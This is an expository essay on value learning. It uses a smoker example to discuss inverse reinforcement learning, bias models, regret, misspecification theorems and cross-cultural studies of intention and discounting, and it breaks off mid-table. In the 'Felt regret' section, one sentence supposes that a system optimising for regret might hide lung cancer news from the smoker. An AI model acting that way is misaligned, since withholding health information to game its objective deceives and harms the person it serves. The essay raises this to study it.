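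A planner with two biases still leaves out all the others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that any list of biases depends on what psychologists know at the time. The list is still growing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, concerns biases that arise from what people pay attention to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most such work also assumes a person's policy stays fixed while the system observes it, which is untrue of a smoker who is cutting down. Another line of work assumes that people's mistakes come from learning and will disappear with more data. *From Observation to Intervention* gives confirmation bias as a counterexample. In experiments, this bias appears as a tendency to learn more from good results than from bad ones, so someone who learned more from each pleasant cigarette than from each coughing fit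 could go on making the same mistake for years. The paper also raises the question of whether behaviour can identify a bias model at all.

### Three readings of one smoker

Even a correct list of biases would not settle which of them are errors. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker some pleasure now and a harm of 10 later, and she smokes on 73% of occasions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with a temperature of 1 infers that, when she decides, smoking seems better to her than not smoking by a margin of 1.

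If she gives the later harm its full weight, the pleasure must be 11, because 11 − 10 = 1, and smoking is worth +1 to her. If she gives the harm half weight, as she would with k = 1 and a delay of one day, the pleasure is only 6, because 6 − 5 = 1. The value of smoking to her then depends on why she gives the harm half weight. If this is a planning error, the harm is really 10 and smoking is worth 6 − 10 = −4. If she really does care half as much about later harm, smoking is worth 6 − 5 = +1.

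| How she treats later harm | Pleasure | Margin when she decides | What smoking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 11 | +1 | +1 |
| Half weight, as an error | 6 | +1 | −4 |
| Half weight, as part of her values | 6 | +1 | +1 |

More data could show whether she gives later harm full or half weight. If she learned that the harm was 12, the margin would fall to −1 with full weight and she would smoke on 27% of occasions, while with half weight it would fall to 0 and she would smoke on 50%. No such experiment could show whether the half weight was an error, because she would make the same decisions either way. The choice between −4 and +1 therefore depends entirely on a normative assumption.

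Evans and colleagues' program infers that someone prefers the café by counting her preferences without the discount. Many people would agree with this inference in the case of doughnuts. But one reader of *Normative assumptions* commented that someone might simply enjoy discounting hyperbolically, and that calling it a bias requires an account of what people care about.

The smoker's own precautions don't settle the question. If she walks to work by a street with no kiosk, like the sophisticated planner avoiding the doughnut shop, she appears to regard her later choice as a mistake. But concluding that it is one assumes that her preferences at home reflect her values better than her preferences at the kiosk. If her values really changed as the cigarette came closer, the detour could instead be an attempt to make her later choice follow her earlier values.

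Once the observer corrects for a bias, the assumed temperature can also change the sign of the answer. At temperature T, smoking on 73% of occasions implies a margin of T. With full weight, smoking is worth T, so the wrong temperature changes only the size of the answer. If the half weight is an error, the pleasure is 5 + T and smoking is worth T − 5. At temperature 6, it would be worth +1 even after the correction.

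### Felt regret

Armstrong considered a normative assumption about regret: what people feel and say when they regret something is true information about their reward function.

In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says "I'm happy" if he gets the sword and "I'm unhappy" if he gets the phone. Let a be how much more he values the sword than the phone. Let s be how much more he values saying "I'm happy" than "I'm unhappy" after getting the sword, and let i be the same for the phone. His words imply that s is at least 0 and i is at most 0 if he is fully rational, and the reverse if he is fully anti-rational. His behaviour gives no information about a, because he does not choose the gift.

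The assumption about regret fixes a, because if he is sorry to get the phone, he values the sword more. But it doesn't settle which planner he has, because it concerns which gift he values, and the rational and anti-rational man both value the sword. The rational man likes saying so, while the anti-rational man would like to lie about it but tells the truth because his planner gets the lie backwards.

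Armstrong then supposes that the man can improve his chances of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and is then pleased to have it, the simplest explanation is that he is rational. He could still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but such a planner takes longer to describe, and the description grows with each new kind of decision in which his actions match his words. Simplicity is not enough to select a sensible decomposition from behaviour alone, but it helps once the observer has assumed that regret is truthful.

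Expressions of regret are only sometimes truthful. A man may tell a formal but much-loved aunt that he is delighted with her present when he is not. An observer who allows for this needs rules for when to trust expressions of regret, and those rules are long and complicated, so simplicity helps much less. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice, so that her regrets carry no information about her preferences. Armstrong also warned that a system relying on regret alone might try to minimise it. It could do this by keeping news about lung cancer from the smoker.

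Most US smokers regret having started, but their regret is evidence about a choice most of them made long ago, and it does not show that smoking a cigarette today is a mistake. A woman may wish she had never become addicted and still judge that, given her addiction, smoking is better than withdrawal. To infer from her regret that each cigarette has a value of −4, the observer needs to know what she regrets and assume that she is right about it.

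### Answers, emotions and narratives

People express more than regret, and a system could take account of the rest by asking questions. Because people sometimes lie or deceive themselves, its designers might use a database of labelled lies to train it to discount unreliable answers. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that the labels would also be human answers. If the same people give both, the labels may be as biased as the answers, and if different people do the labelling, the system uses one group's biases to judge another's.

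He suggests looking instead at how people decide that a choice is irrational. Logic is part of the answer, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But nobody thinks a man is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. People do object when his choice changes for a reason they consider irrelevant, so a standard of rationality is largely a theory about which reasons should not affect a choice.

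Armstrong uses anchoring, the effect of an arbitrary number on what people will pay, to show how much the setting affects whether we call an influence a bias. When the number is random and the room is calm, almost everyone calls the effect a bias. If the seller instead compliments some buyers and insults others, and those complimented offer more, the effect looks less like a mistake. If the seller does this in front of an audience of millions, Armstrong would regard paying less after an insult as perfectly rational. The pattern of offers could be the same in all three cases, so the difference in judgement must come from a view about which influences are relevant to people's values.

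He traces that view to narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. These stories contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small separate preferences. People tend to dismiss an isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion that they could lose without changing who they are. He proposes that designers first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train a system to recognise them. The system would then learn from many human answers and ask its own questions. He expects this to be more stable than letting the system form its own categories, though he gives no test of the idea.

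In a narrative about addiction, the smoker's craving is a compulsion and the half weight is an error, but in a narrative about someone who has always lived for the moment, the half weight is part of her character. Armstrong accepts that people's narratives are inconsistent and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

### The person's own algorithm

Regrets and answers are both behaviour, so we cannot use them to distinguish two people who do and say the same things for different reasons. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong adds another possibility, direct access to the mental models people use to judge situations. He describes these models as fragments, such as "he's being silly" or "I want chocolate now", that people call to mind and quickly dismiss.

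His main example is the poker player Alice, whose move depends on her belief as well as her wish:

| What Alice wants | She expects to win the hand | She expects to lose the hand |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Calls | Folds |
| To lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

Asking her what she wants may not help, because people have strong motives to mislead others about poker strategy and attraction, as *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out.

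*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* looks at her decision procedure instead. It combines two estimates of her chance of winning, h₁ from the cards and h₂ from Bob's behaviour:

w = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight Alice gives to her cards. One version of Alice calls if w is above 0.5, and another calls if it is below. Suppose that her cards are strong and Bob seems confident, so that h₁ is high and h₂ is low. An Alice who trusts the cards (a = 1) and calls when w is high will call, and so will an Alice who trusts Bob's manner (a = 0) and calls when w is low, even though the first appears to be trying to win and the second appears to be trying to lose.

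Reading Alice's procedure avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies only to policies. It still assumes that the judgements inside her procedure are her values. The observer also has to interpret the procedure's parts. The number h₂ might be an estimate of Bob's cards based on his manner, or Alice might think Bob bluffs and take his confidence as a sign of a weak hand. Armstrong suggests looking at how the number changes. If it becomes a better guide to Bob's cards each time he shows them, that supports reading it as an estimate of his hand.

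Even this test can fail. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to point his partner Alice to "dolphin". Her model of his associations is so poor that she picks "New York", and each round makes the model worse. An observer might conclude that she is trying to lose. Armstrong would check whether she uses the same model whenever she thinks about Bob. If she does, that would suggest she is trying to understand him and failing.

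One objection to the poker example is that the rest of Alice's life, such as her response when Bob flirts with her, would reveal her motive. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong replies that people can infer her motive from such evidence only because they already assume a great deal about how humans behave. This makes him optimistic, because if people share these assumptions, designers could extract them from human brains and build them into value learning. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

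A critic in the comments answered that the assumptions in people's heads are as hard to identify as their preferences, since finding either means interpreting a brain. Armstrong agreed that finding the assumptions was no easier, but thought that both could be done. The critic added that when people imagine someone else, their brains contain a model of that person's likes and dislikes, which the system would have to avoid mistaking for their own. She also expected most neuroscientists to say that they could not extract such models within ten years. Still, she called this the approach to value learning she was most optimistic about.

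A complete account of the smoker's brain might show that she represents the later harm as 10 and then halves it before deciding. This would be more informative than her purchases because it would show where the half weight enters. It would not by itself show that halving is a mistake, since a person who cared less about the future might decide the same way. If another part of her brain marked the result as wrong, the case for an error would be stronger, but an observer would still have to decide which part to treat as correct.

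### When a small error becomes a large one

Any of these assumptions will be at least slightly wrong about a real person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a slightly wrong planner can lead us to infer very wrong values.

In one formal model, a person with reward function R* behaves according to a planner g, while an observer assumes a planner f. The observer infers a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*), so the assumed planner reproduces the person's behavior. The distance between R and R* ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. The distance sets an upper limit on how much the person can lose if a system follows R instead of R*.

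An assumed planner f is robust to the actual planner g, within an error ε, if every reward function an observer assuming f could infer lies within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that f would be accurate to within ε if it were correct, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f and g differ somewhere. Except in the simplest setting, the assumption of perfect rationality fails the accuracy requirement for small ε, even when people are perfectly rational, because two reward functions can share a best policy but rank the other policies differently.

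Skalse and Abate's first theorem shows that noisy rationality is robust if and only if the person behaves as a noisily rational person would if her reward function were within ε of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result because it assumes a mistake of this kind. If a demonstrator behaves as though she had a nearby reward function, the error in the inferred rewards stays bounded, and a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred rewards.

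The smoker with a half-weight error also behaves like a noisily rational person for whom the later harm is 5. In a choice between smoking and not smoking, that person's values rank the options in the opposite order from the smoker's own, so the distance between the two sets of values is 1, the largest possible.

Skalse and Abate proved that small changes in behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred rewards if and only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. They also proved that no planner whose behaviour varies continuously with the rewards meets this condition, and that includes noisy rationality. For example, a smoker with a margin of +0.004 smokes on 50.1% of occasions, and one with a margin of −0.004 on 49.9%. Their values are opposed, but an observer could easily mistake one for the other. Little is at stake in this example, but setting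 a minimum size for the reward function would not remove the problem, because nearly all of that size may come from rewards the smoker gets whatever she does.

Errors about discounting have larger consequences. Suppose a person can go straight to her destination or stop on the way, and she values anything one step later at 0.9 of its present value. If we change her reward function by adding 900 for making the stop and subtracting 1,000 for the step after it, she behaves as before, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the two changes cancel. At a discount factor of 0.89, the same changes make the stop worth 10 more, because 900 − 890 = 10. An observer who assumes 0.89 cannot tell from her behaviour which of the two reward functions is hers, even though they may favour different routes under his assumption.

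Skalse and Abate proved that, in any environment where actions have consequences, if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no error limit below 0.5 holds for every reward function. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have the exact figure.

Skalse and Abate proved the same for errors about what actions lead to. Suppose a smoker acts on a 10% risk of illness and the observer assumes 11%. Subtracting 900 from her reward if she falls ill and adding 100 if she does not leaves the expected value of smoking unchanged at a risk of 10%, but lowers it by 10 at a risk of 11%. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An observer who does not know that the kiosk had run out of gum will conclude that the smoker turned it down.

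By contrast, with the noisily rational planner, a wrong temperature does not change the order of the inferred rewards, because it multiplies them all by the same positive number. This is why the smoker's result kept its sign at every temperature when she gave later harm full weight. This reasoning does not cover an observer who also has to correct for a bias and takes the size of the harm from another source.

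These theorems describe the worst case, so a planner fails the test if even one reward function is badly misread. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor could reverse a margin of 1 only if the hidden rewards for one cigarette included a gain of about 90 and a later loss of about 100. An observer who knew that no cigarette mattered that much could rule this out. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this kind of way, but warn that the true one must remain among them. The restriction would also be another assumption about what people value.

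They recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the rewards it infers and combining it with other sources of data. For the smoker, the half weight creates a much larger error than any of these. An assistant that buys her cigarettes leaves her worse off by 4 each time if the half weight is an error, and one that withholds them leaves her worse off by 1 if the half weight is part of her values.

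## How judgements of motive and rationality differ between cultures

Whether the smoker makes an error by giving later harm half weight depends on who is judging her, so it matters how much judges differ. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements contingent and support the claim with a short list of psychological studies. Other researchers have tested people in many more places and found both large differences and considerable agreement. Observers in these studies usually judge something related to what a person really values, such as why he acted as he did or how much blame he deserves, and rarely judge his values directly.

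### Character or circumstances

In her 1984 study, Joan Miller asked children and adults in India and the United States to explain other people's bad behaviour. According to *Social Cognitions*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, the explanations of children aged 8 and 11 did not differ between the countries. Among 15-year-olds and adults, Americans pointed more often to the person's character, and Indians to the circumstances.

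A difference that appears between the ages of 11 and 15 seems to be learned. Miller also considered whether the two groups simply had different experiences or information, but in the summary that Armstrong and Mindermann quote, she attributed the difference instead to contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is.

*Culture and Cause* reports a similar contrast between Americans and Chinese. Students from the two countries saw different causes in social events but not in physical ones, so the difference seems to concern how they understand behaviour rather than causes in general. English-language newspapers also explained the same crimes more by the criminal's character than Chinese-language newspapers did. The newspapers are weaker evidence about ordinary observers, because reporters may follow conventions that their readers do not share.

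These differences are a matter of degree. Psychologists generally regard the fundamental attribution error as universal. It is the tendency to explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. According to the textbook, culture may affect how and when people make this error.

Even a difference of degree can change what an observer infers about someone's wants. Suppose a man accepts a cigarette from his father-in-law at a wedding. Two observers each start with an even chance that he wants to smoke, and both think that a man who wants to smoke would accept 95% of the time. The first thinks that a man who doesn't want to smoke would accept only 20% of the time, so she ends up 83% sure that he wants the cigarette (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83). The second thinks that hardly anyone refuses a father-in-law, and that a man who doesn't want to smoke would still accept 80%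 of the time. He ends up only 54% sure, although both observers saw the same thing and reasoned correctly from it.

The two observers could settle part of their disagreement by finding out what guests do when the father-in-law is out of the room. But if the man refuses then, they still have to decide whether his refusal or his acceptance shows what he wants, since he may like smoking only in company. So an assumption about how strongly circumstances influence behaviour is partly an ordinary prediction and partly a normative judgement.

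Armstrong and Mindermann also say that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. They cite a 2001 review by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, which found that East Asians tend to think more holistically and Westerners more analytically. Analytic thinkers rely more on formal logic, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to the whole situation and are more willing to accept claims that seem to conflict. Observers with these two styles might disagree about whether someone who makes inconsistent choices has made a mistake. However, the review is mainly about people's own reasoning, and someone who tolerates contradictions in their own thinking may still object to them in other people's.

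### Disagreement within one culture

People with similar upbringings also disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky put the Allais paradox to their subjects in 1974. One form of the paradox is a lottery with 100 tickets, in which a player chooses between a safe option and a risky one before drawing a ticket. On tickets 1 to 25, the safe option pays $30. The risky option pays $40 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. On the remaining 75 tickets, both options pay $30 in one version of the game and nothing in the other.

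The sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, implies that the last 75 tickets should not affect the choice, since they pay the same either way. A player who takes the safe option in one version should therefore take it in both. Many people take it only in the version where it guarantees $30, and choose the risky option in the other.

Such a player's choices make it hard for an observer to tell what money is worth to her. If she is a sound planner who maximises expected value, her safe choice implies that $30 is worth more than 80% as much to her as $40, and her risky choice implies that it is worth less than that, so no reward function for money alone fits both. The observer can call one of the choices a mistake, but then he has to decide which. Or he can say that she values certainty for its own sake and made no mistake.

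Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage made choices that violated his own theory when he first met the Allais paradox, then convinced himself that he had made an error. Maurice Allais, the economist who devised the problem, thought the same pattern of choices was reasonable.

Slovic and Tversky gave their subjects an argument for whichever position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. They had only 29 subjects, who played for imaginary money. Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 volunteers whose pay depended on their choices. At first 87 complied with the principle and 60 broke it. After reading an argument for the other side, 32 of the 60 complied and 33 of the 87 stopped complying. The number complying only fell from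 87 to 86, although 44% of the volunteers had switched. Some would probably have switched without any argument, because people often choose differently when they face the same gamble again.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles they would like their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Of these, 75% then broke it in their choices. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34% of the people who had broken it changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle and the other half did neither. These results support Savage more than the earlier experiments do. People seem to like the principle better when it is stated in general terms than when they see what it requires in a particular gamble.

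Armstrong and Mindermann object to letting each person decide which of her own choices were mistakes, because her answer would depend on her history and on how someone put the question. They cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions changes what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A smoker asked whether her half weight was an error might call last night's cigarette a lapse if she had just read a leaflet about lung disease, but a pleasure if she had just had a good dinner with friends.

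### Intention and blame in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared how much weight people give to intentions when they judge a wrong. The researchers interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a traditional rural community that the researchers classed as Western.

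Each participant heard four short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took someone's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose, and in others by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. Other versions did not state his intention but gave him a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward he deserved and what others would think of him.

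Across all the societies, an intended or motivated act had five times the odds of being rated one point more harshly on the five-point scale. The published estimates imply that this factor was about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 in one a standard deviation above it. The effects were largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect of intention overall among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

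The effect of intention also depended heavily on the story. Intention multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by about 1.5 for eating forbidden food. The societies differed most in the weight they gave to intention when judging theft, and hardly at all when judging forbidden food.

Each society's sample had only about 32 people, so comparing deliberate with accidental poisoning in one society means comparing roughly 8 people with 8 others. With so few people, finding no significant effect is weak evidence that intention plays no part. The broad contrast between the Western communities and the others is based on more data.

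In another set of stories, one man hit another and participants heard an excuse. In virtually every society, they blamed him much less if he had acted in self-defence or had needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. This was true even in Yasawa, where intention had made little difference in the other stories. Insanity and honest mistakes greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not in Yasawa. When a man hit a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing that this was praiseworthy, no society treated his belief as an excuse.

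The ten societies largely agreed on which excuses were good and which were poor, but they gave some of them very different weights. This agreement counts against the idea that an observer could be brought up to hold any standard at all.

However, the ratings measure blame, which is different from a judgement of motive. Someone can know that a man took the wrong bag by accident and still want him punished. Two observers could infer the same reward function from his actions and disagree only about what he deserves. An AI system that learns from people's approval would still pick up that disagreement. If raters compare a reply that consoles the man with one that tells him to make amends, the developers see which reply the raters picked, but not whether the raters disagree about what he wanted or about how much that matters.

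### Differences between situations

Clark Barrett, who led the ten-society study, and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later argued in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) that it would be wrong to rank whole cultures by how much they care about other minds. They contend that people everywhere consider mental states in some situations and disregard them in others.

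They point out that the weight of intention in the ten-society data varied about as much between stories as between societies. They also cite a larger variation in how harshly each society judged the act in each story, but that figure covers judgements regardless of intention, so it is weaker support for their view than it seems. An additional analysis by Barrett and colleagues is more relevant, because it estimated how much the effect of intention depended on the particular combination of society and story. The variance for that combination was 0.23, close to the 0.26 for society and the 0.25 for story in the main analysis. Culture and situation both matter on these numbers, and neither clearly dominates.

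Ethnographers' reports seem to show a starker difference. Curtin and colleagues searched an archive covering 146 societies for rules that impose the same punishment or compensation for a harm, usually a death, whether or not it was intended. Of the 38 societies with relevant information, 16 had such a rule. Of the 71 with information on collective guilt, 45 held a whole group responsible for what one member did. Barrett and Saxe reply that such rules are usually confined to killings, and that many are meant to compensate the victim's family and keep the peace. The Igbo, whom Curtin and colleagues placed in an intermediate category, distinguish murder from manslaughter and negotiate the settlement case by case.

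Madagascar offers a clearer example of people who understand an intention and set it aside. Many Malagasy believe that incest brings failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people take intention into account when judging other wrongs. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and replaces it, while someone who does it on purpose faces a village assembly and has to pay extra damages. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people understand the role of intention well even in cases of incest. They think about who is to blame and about the more troubling question of what such an act means for society.

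Americans sometimes disregard intentions too. Even without legal training, they tend to ignore what a driver meant to do when judging whether he broke a speed limit, but consider it when judging whether he drove recklessly. American students also held a truck driver more liable for hitting a cyclist if he was driving for a business, although his state of mind was the same.

The Ku Waru people of highland Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, a view that bears more directly on value learning. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey studied transcripts of their legal disputes and found that speakers almost never attributed a specific thought to someone else. The speakers argued that only God could know a person's reasons. Ku Waru parents and young children also mention particular beliefs and desires much less often than comparable North American families do, but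 they talk about lying and deceit much more. Rumsey concluded that the Ku Waru think about other people's intentions as much as anyone does, and that the saying is a warning against believing what people claim about their own intentions.

If Rumsey is right, the Ku Waru hold a different normative assumption about testimony. When a smoker says she wants to quit, a trusting observer takes this as strong evidence that her purchases are mistakes. A Ku Waru observer might think a smoker would say this whether or not it was true, and give more weight to her purchases.

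### Impatience in 61 countries

A present bias is the error that would turn the smoker's +1 into −4, so it matters whether people everywhere have one. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money at different times. In the American version, participants could have $500 immediately or $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 then saw offers of $600 and $750. The researchers adjusted the amounts to local incomes, and nobody received the money they chose.

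Scores could range from 0, for participants who always waited for gains and paid early, to 19, for those who always did the opposite. The average was 10.3. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but people in the same country also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 3.9 in Japan and 3.0 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores.

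The researchers also looked for inconsistent patterns of choice. Someone shows a present bias in this test if she prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. Some people in every country chose this way, and differences between countries explained only 8% of the variation. At least one of the inconsistent patterns appeared in 54% of participants. The most common was treating gains and payments differently, by preferring to receive $500 now rather than $550 later but also preferring to pay $500 now rather than $550 later. This pattern concerns timing, unlike loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

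A value learner whose model of the planner includes present bias would therefore describe some people accurately in all 61 countries. But the experiment recorded only what people chose for themselves, not whether they thought another person's impatience was a mistake. Present bias could be equally common in two countries whose people disagree about whether it is a failing.

Ruggeri and colleagues note that psychologists often treat discounting as an anomaly, but argue that preferring immediate money is rational in a bad financial environment. For example, if prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of it buys only what about $367 buys today, so even a very patient person should take $500 now instead. The researchers found that people in countries with very high inflation had a much stronger preference for immediate gains. Yet higher inflation went with less present bias, perhaps partly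 because people who always want the money sooner don't reverse their choice when both payments are delayed. An observer from a country with stable prices who mistook their impatience for present bias would often be wrong, because many of them would also take the earlier payment if the choice were between one year and two.

Even after correcting for inflation, the observer would still have to decide how much patience is right. *Universal time preference* pools several international studies and finds especially high patience in English-speaking countries and in central and northern Europe. A designer who grew up in one of these places might take the local average as the standard for sound planning, and the system would then treat greater impatience elsewhere as an error to correct. A designer from a less patient country might instead treat the same choices as showing what people want.

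### How upbringing could produce the differences

People's assumptions about behaviour could come from watching others (induction) or from being taught by them (socialisation). *Culture and Cause* attributes the differences between American and Chinese assumptions, which it calls implicit theories, to both.

Induction could lead sensible people to different assumptions because behaviour is more informative in some places than in others. If rice is the only food available, an observer can't tell whether a man likes rice from seeing him eat it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in societies with rigid social roles, where a person's motives add little to what an observer can already predict from his position. Curtin and colleagues found that people in societies with tighter kinship ties excused accidents and mistakes less, but this is only a correlation across ten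 societies, and tight kinship may go together with many other things. If the explanation from induction is right, observers in each place could have assumptions that work well for their own neighbours but badly for people elsewhere.

Local conditions can also affect what counts as a reasonable mistake. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may expect everyone to check that a substance is safe before putting it in a well, and so may blame a man who poisons the well by accident almost as much as one who does it deliberately. Americans argue in the same way about lead in toy paint. American courts have disagreed about whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take.

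Teaching could have a more direct effect. In some societies of the western Pacific, parents discourage children from talking about other people's thoughts and feelings and direct their attention to what anyone can see, such as crying instead of sadness. McNamara and colleagues compared adults from one such society, the indigenous iTaukei of Yasawa, with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The iTaukei judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups. But when the experimenters first got people to think about thoughts, the iTaukei changed their judgements the most. They could evidently take a person's thoughts into account, but perhaps did not usually do so. Because the iTaukei and Indo-Fijians both live in Fiji, the difference between them is less likely to come from the country's laws or economy.

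The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role, proposing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn to read minds from those around them. Lillard's *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* had earlier asked how much of the European-American theory of mind, the everyday understanding of mental states and behaviour, is universal. Barrett and Saxe compare the kind of ability Heyes describes to riding a bicycle, which becomes effortless with practice but nobody can do in a place without bicycles. On Heyes's view, a child might have to learn from adults that a person's reasons matter when he harms someone, and a child who never learned this could not judge that way.

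Barrett and Saxe find no society that lacks mind-reading. Every society in the ten-society study accepted some reasons for hitting a man as excuses, and the Malagasy and the Ku Waru both reason about intentions in everyday life. This is good evidence against the idea that some cultures never acquired mind-reading, but it doesn't refute Heyes, because every society might teach it. In a comparison of adults from ten societies, a skill that all children learn from adults would look much the same as one that evolved.

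## What evolution contributes to how people read each other's values

People infer each other's wants every day and mostly agree about them, which seems to show that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is wrong. Suppose a host sees a guest looking at the cake and offers her a slice. The other guests would also have guessed that she wanted it, she agrees that she did, and the host correctly predicts that she will accept a second. He appears to have inferred her values from her behaviour and to have evidence that he was right.

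### A shared way of reading people

Armstrong's answer is that the host relied on an assumption that everyone at the table shares. In his rough picture, each person has an empathy module, E, which estimates what someone wants from what she does, and a prediction module, P, which uses the estimate to forecast what she will do next. He supposes that both modules evolved and that they vary little from person to person. Let h be the guest's visible behaviour, and h⁺ the same history as she knows it, including her private deliberations. If E₁ is the host's module, E₂ another guest's and E₃ her own, then

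E₁(h) ≈ E₂(h) ≈ E₃(h⁺).

The two observers agree because they have nearly the same module, and she agrees with them because she applies that module to herself. P makes good forecasts from E's estimates because E and P evolved together. None of this contradicts the theorem, because E is a normative assumption.

The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If E misreads people in some systematic way, all three people will make the same mistake. Predicting behavior correctly doesn't show which reading is right either, since the rational and anti-rational readings of someone who takes cake predict the same choice.

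In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest how such a module could have arisen. Ancestral humans needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person could use their own brain as a model of another's by imagining being in that person's place. This imagining isn't fully separate from a person's own feelings, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Natural selection may also have reused the same machinery for imagining oneself. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated. If it is roughly right, people inherited the assumption that others work as they do, and a smoker understands her own craving partly through the same machinery that her neighbours use to understand her.

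A template becomes less useful as the other mind becomes less like one's own. Armstrong expects E and P to fail for people who have modified their own minds, for AI systems and for mergers of the two. For example, a smoker who could edit her brain might remove either her craving or her fear of illness. Either edit would leave her content, and observers would have no experience of such people to help them judge which served her better. Armstrong otherwise counts a wide range of situations as typical. He thinks the characters in *Star Trek*, as slight variants of modern humans, are more typical than people in seventh-century China, but he considers both very typical compared with the full range of possible minds.

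An AI system has the same difficulty understanding people. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining itself in the person's place. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it has to learn a model of humans from scratch, as something unlike itself.

Armstrong also says that the modules differ somewhat between people and between cultures, citing Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians. In his example, programmers train a system to detect clickbait. They collect headlines that people click on but, in the programmers' opinion, don't really want to read, then adjust the system until its output looks right to them. Both steps put the programmers' own readings of other people into the system. This does little harm where most people would agree with the programmers, but the system may work badly for other people or new kinds of material.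 Armstrong concludes that gut feeling is a good guide when one human reads another, and that his theorem matters more for powerful AI systems that could make the world very strange.

His account explains why people agree, but agreement is poor evidence that the modules evolved. People who grew up watching similar behaviour, or whose parents taught them similar things about it, would also agree.

### Biases that would have suited an ancestor

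Evolution might also help a designer to work out the planner. People have little time and limited brains, so a shortcut that sometimes fails can still be the best use of what they have. A mind that makes the best use of its limited resources is resource-rational, and *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) claims that models of such minds can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. A shortcut that looks foolish now might have been the best one available in the environments where humans evolved. A designer could then try to calculate the human planner:

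p* = the planner with the highest average value of (reward under R − cost of thinking) across ancestral environments.

The designer would take p*, with all its biases, as the likely planner and use it to infer values from modern behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject one of its premises. Planners spread according to how many surviving descendants their owners left, whatever the owners' reward function R, so selection would favour p* only if R was roughly the same as reproductive success. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals certainly do not match reproductive success. Some researchers who use resource rationality treat it only as a way to search for likely mental mechanisms, and accept that it could not prove people are rational.

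Present bias is one apparent error that can come out as rational on this view. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for fruit to ripen. Crows may eat the fruit first, so the bird should discount later meals. The fruit may also ripen early. If it is worth V and due at time T, crows arrive at rate r and the chance of early ripening is q per day, its value at the outset is

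V × [(q ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−rT)) + (1 − qT) × e^(−rT)].

The first part of the sum covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on time. Suppose raspberries are worth 100 calories and due in 10 days, while blackberries are worth 125 and due in 20. Let q be 4% and r be 5% a day, and suppose the bird can watch only one bush.

| When the bird decides | Expected calories from raspberries | Expected calories from blackberries |
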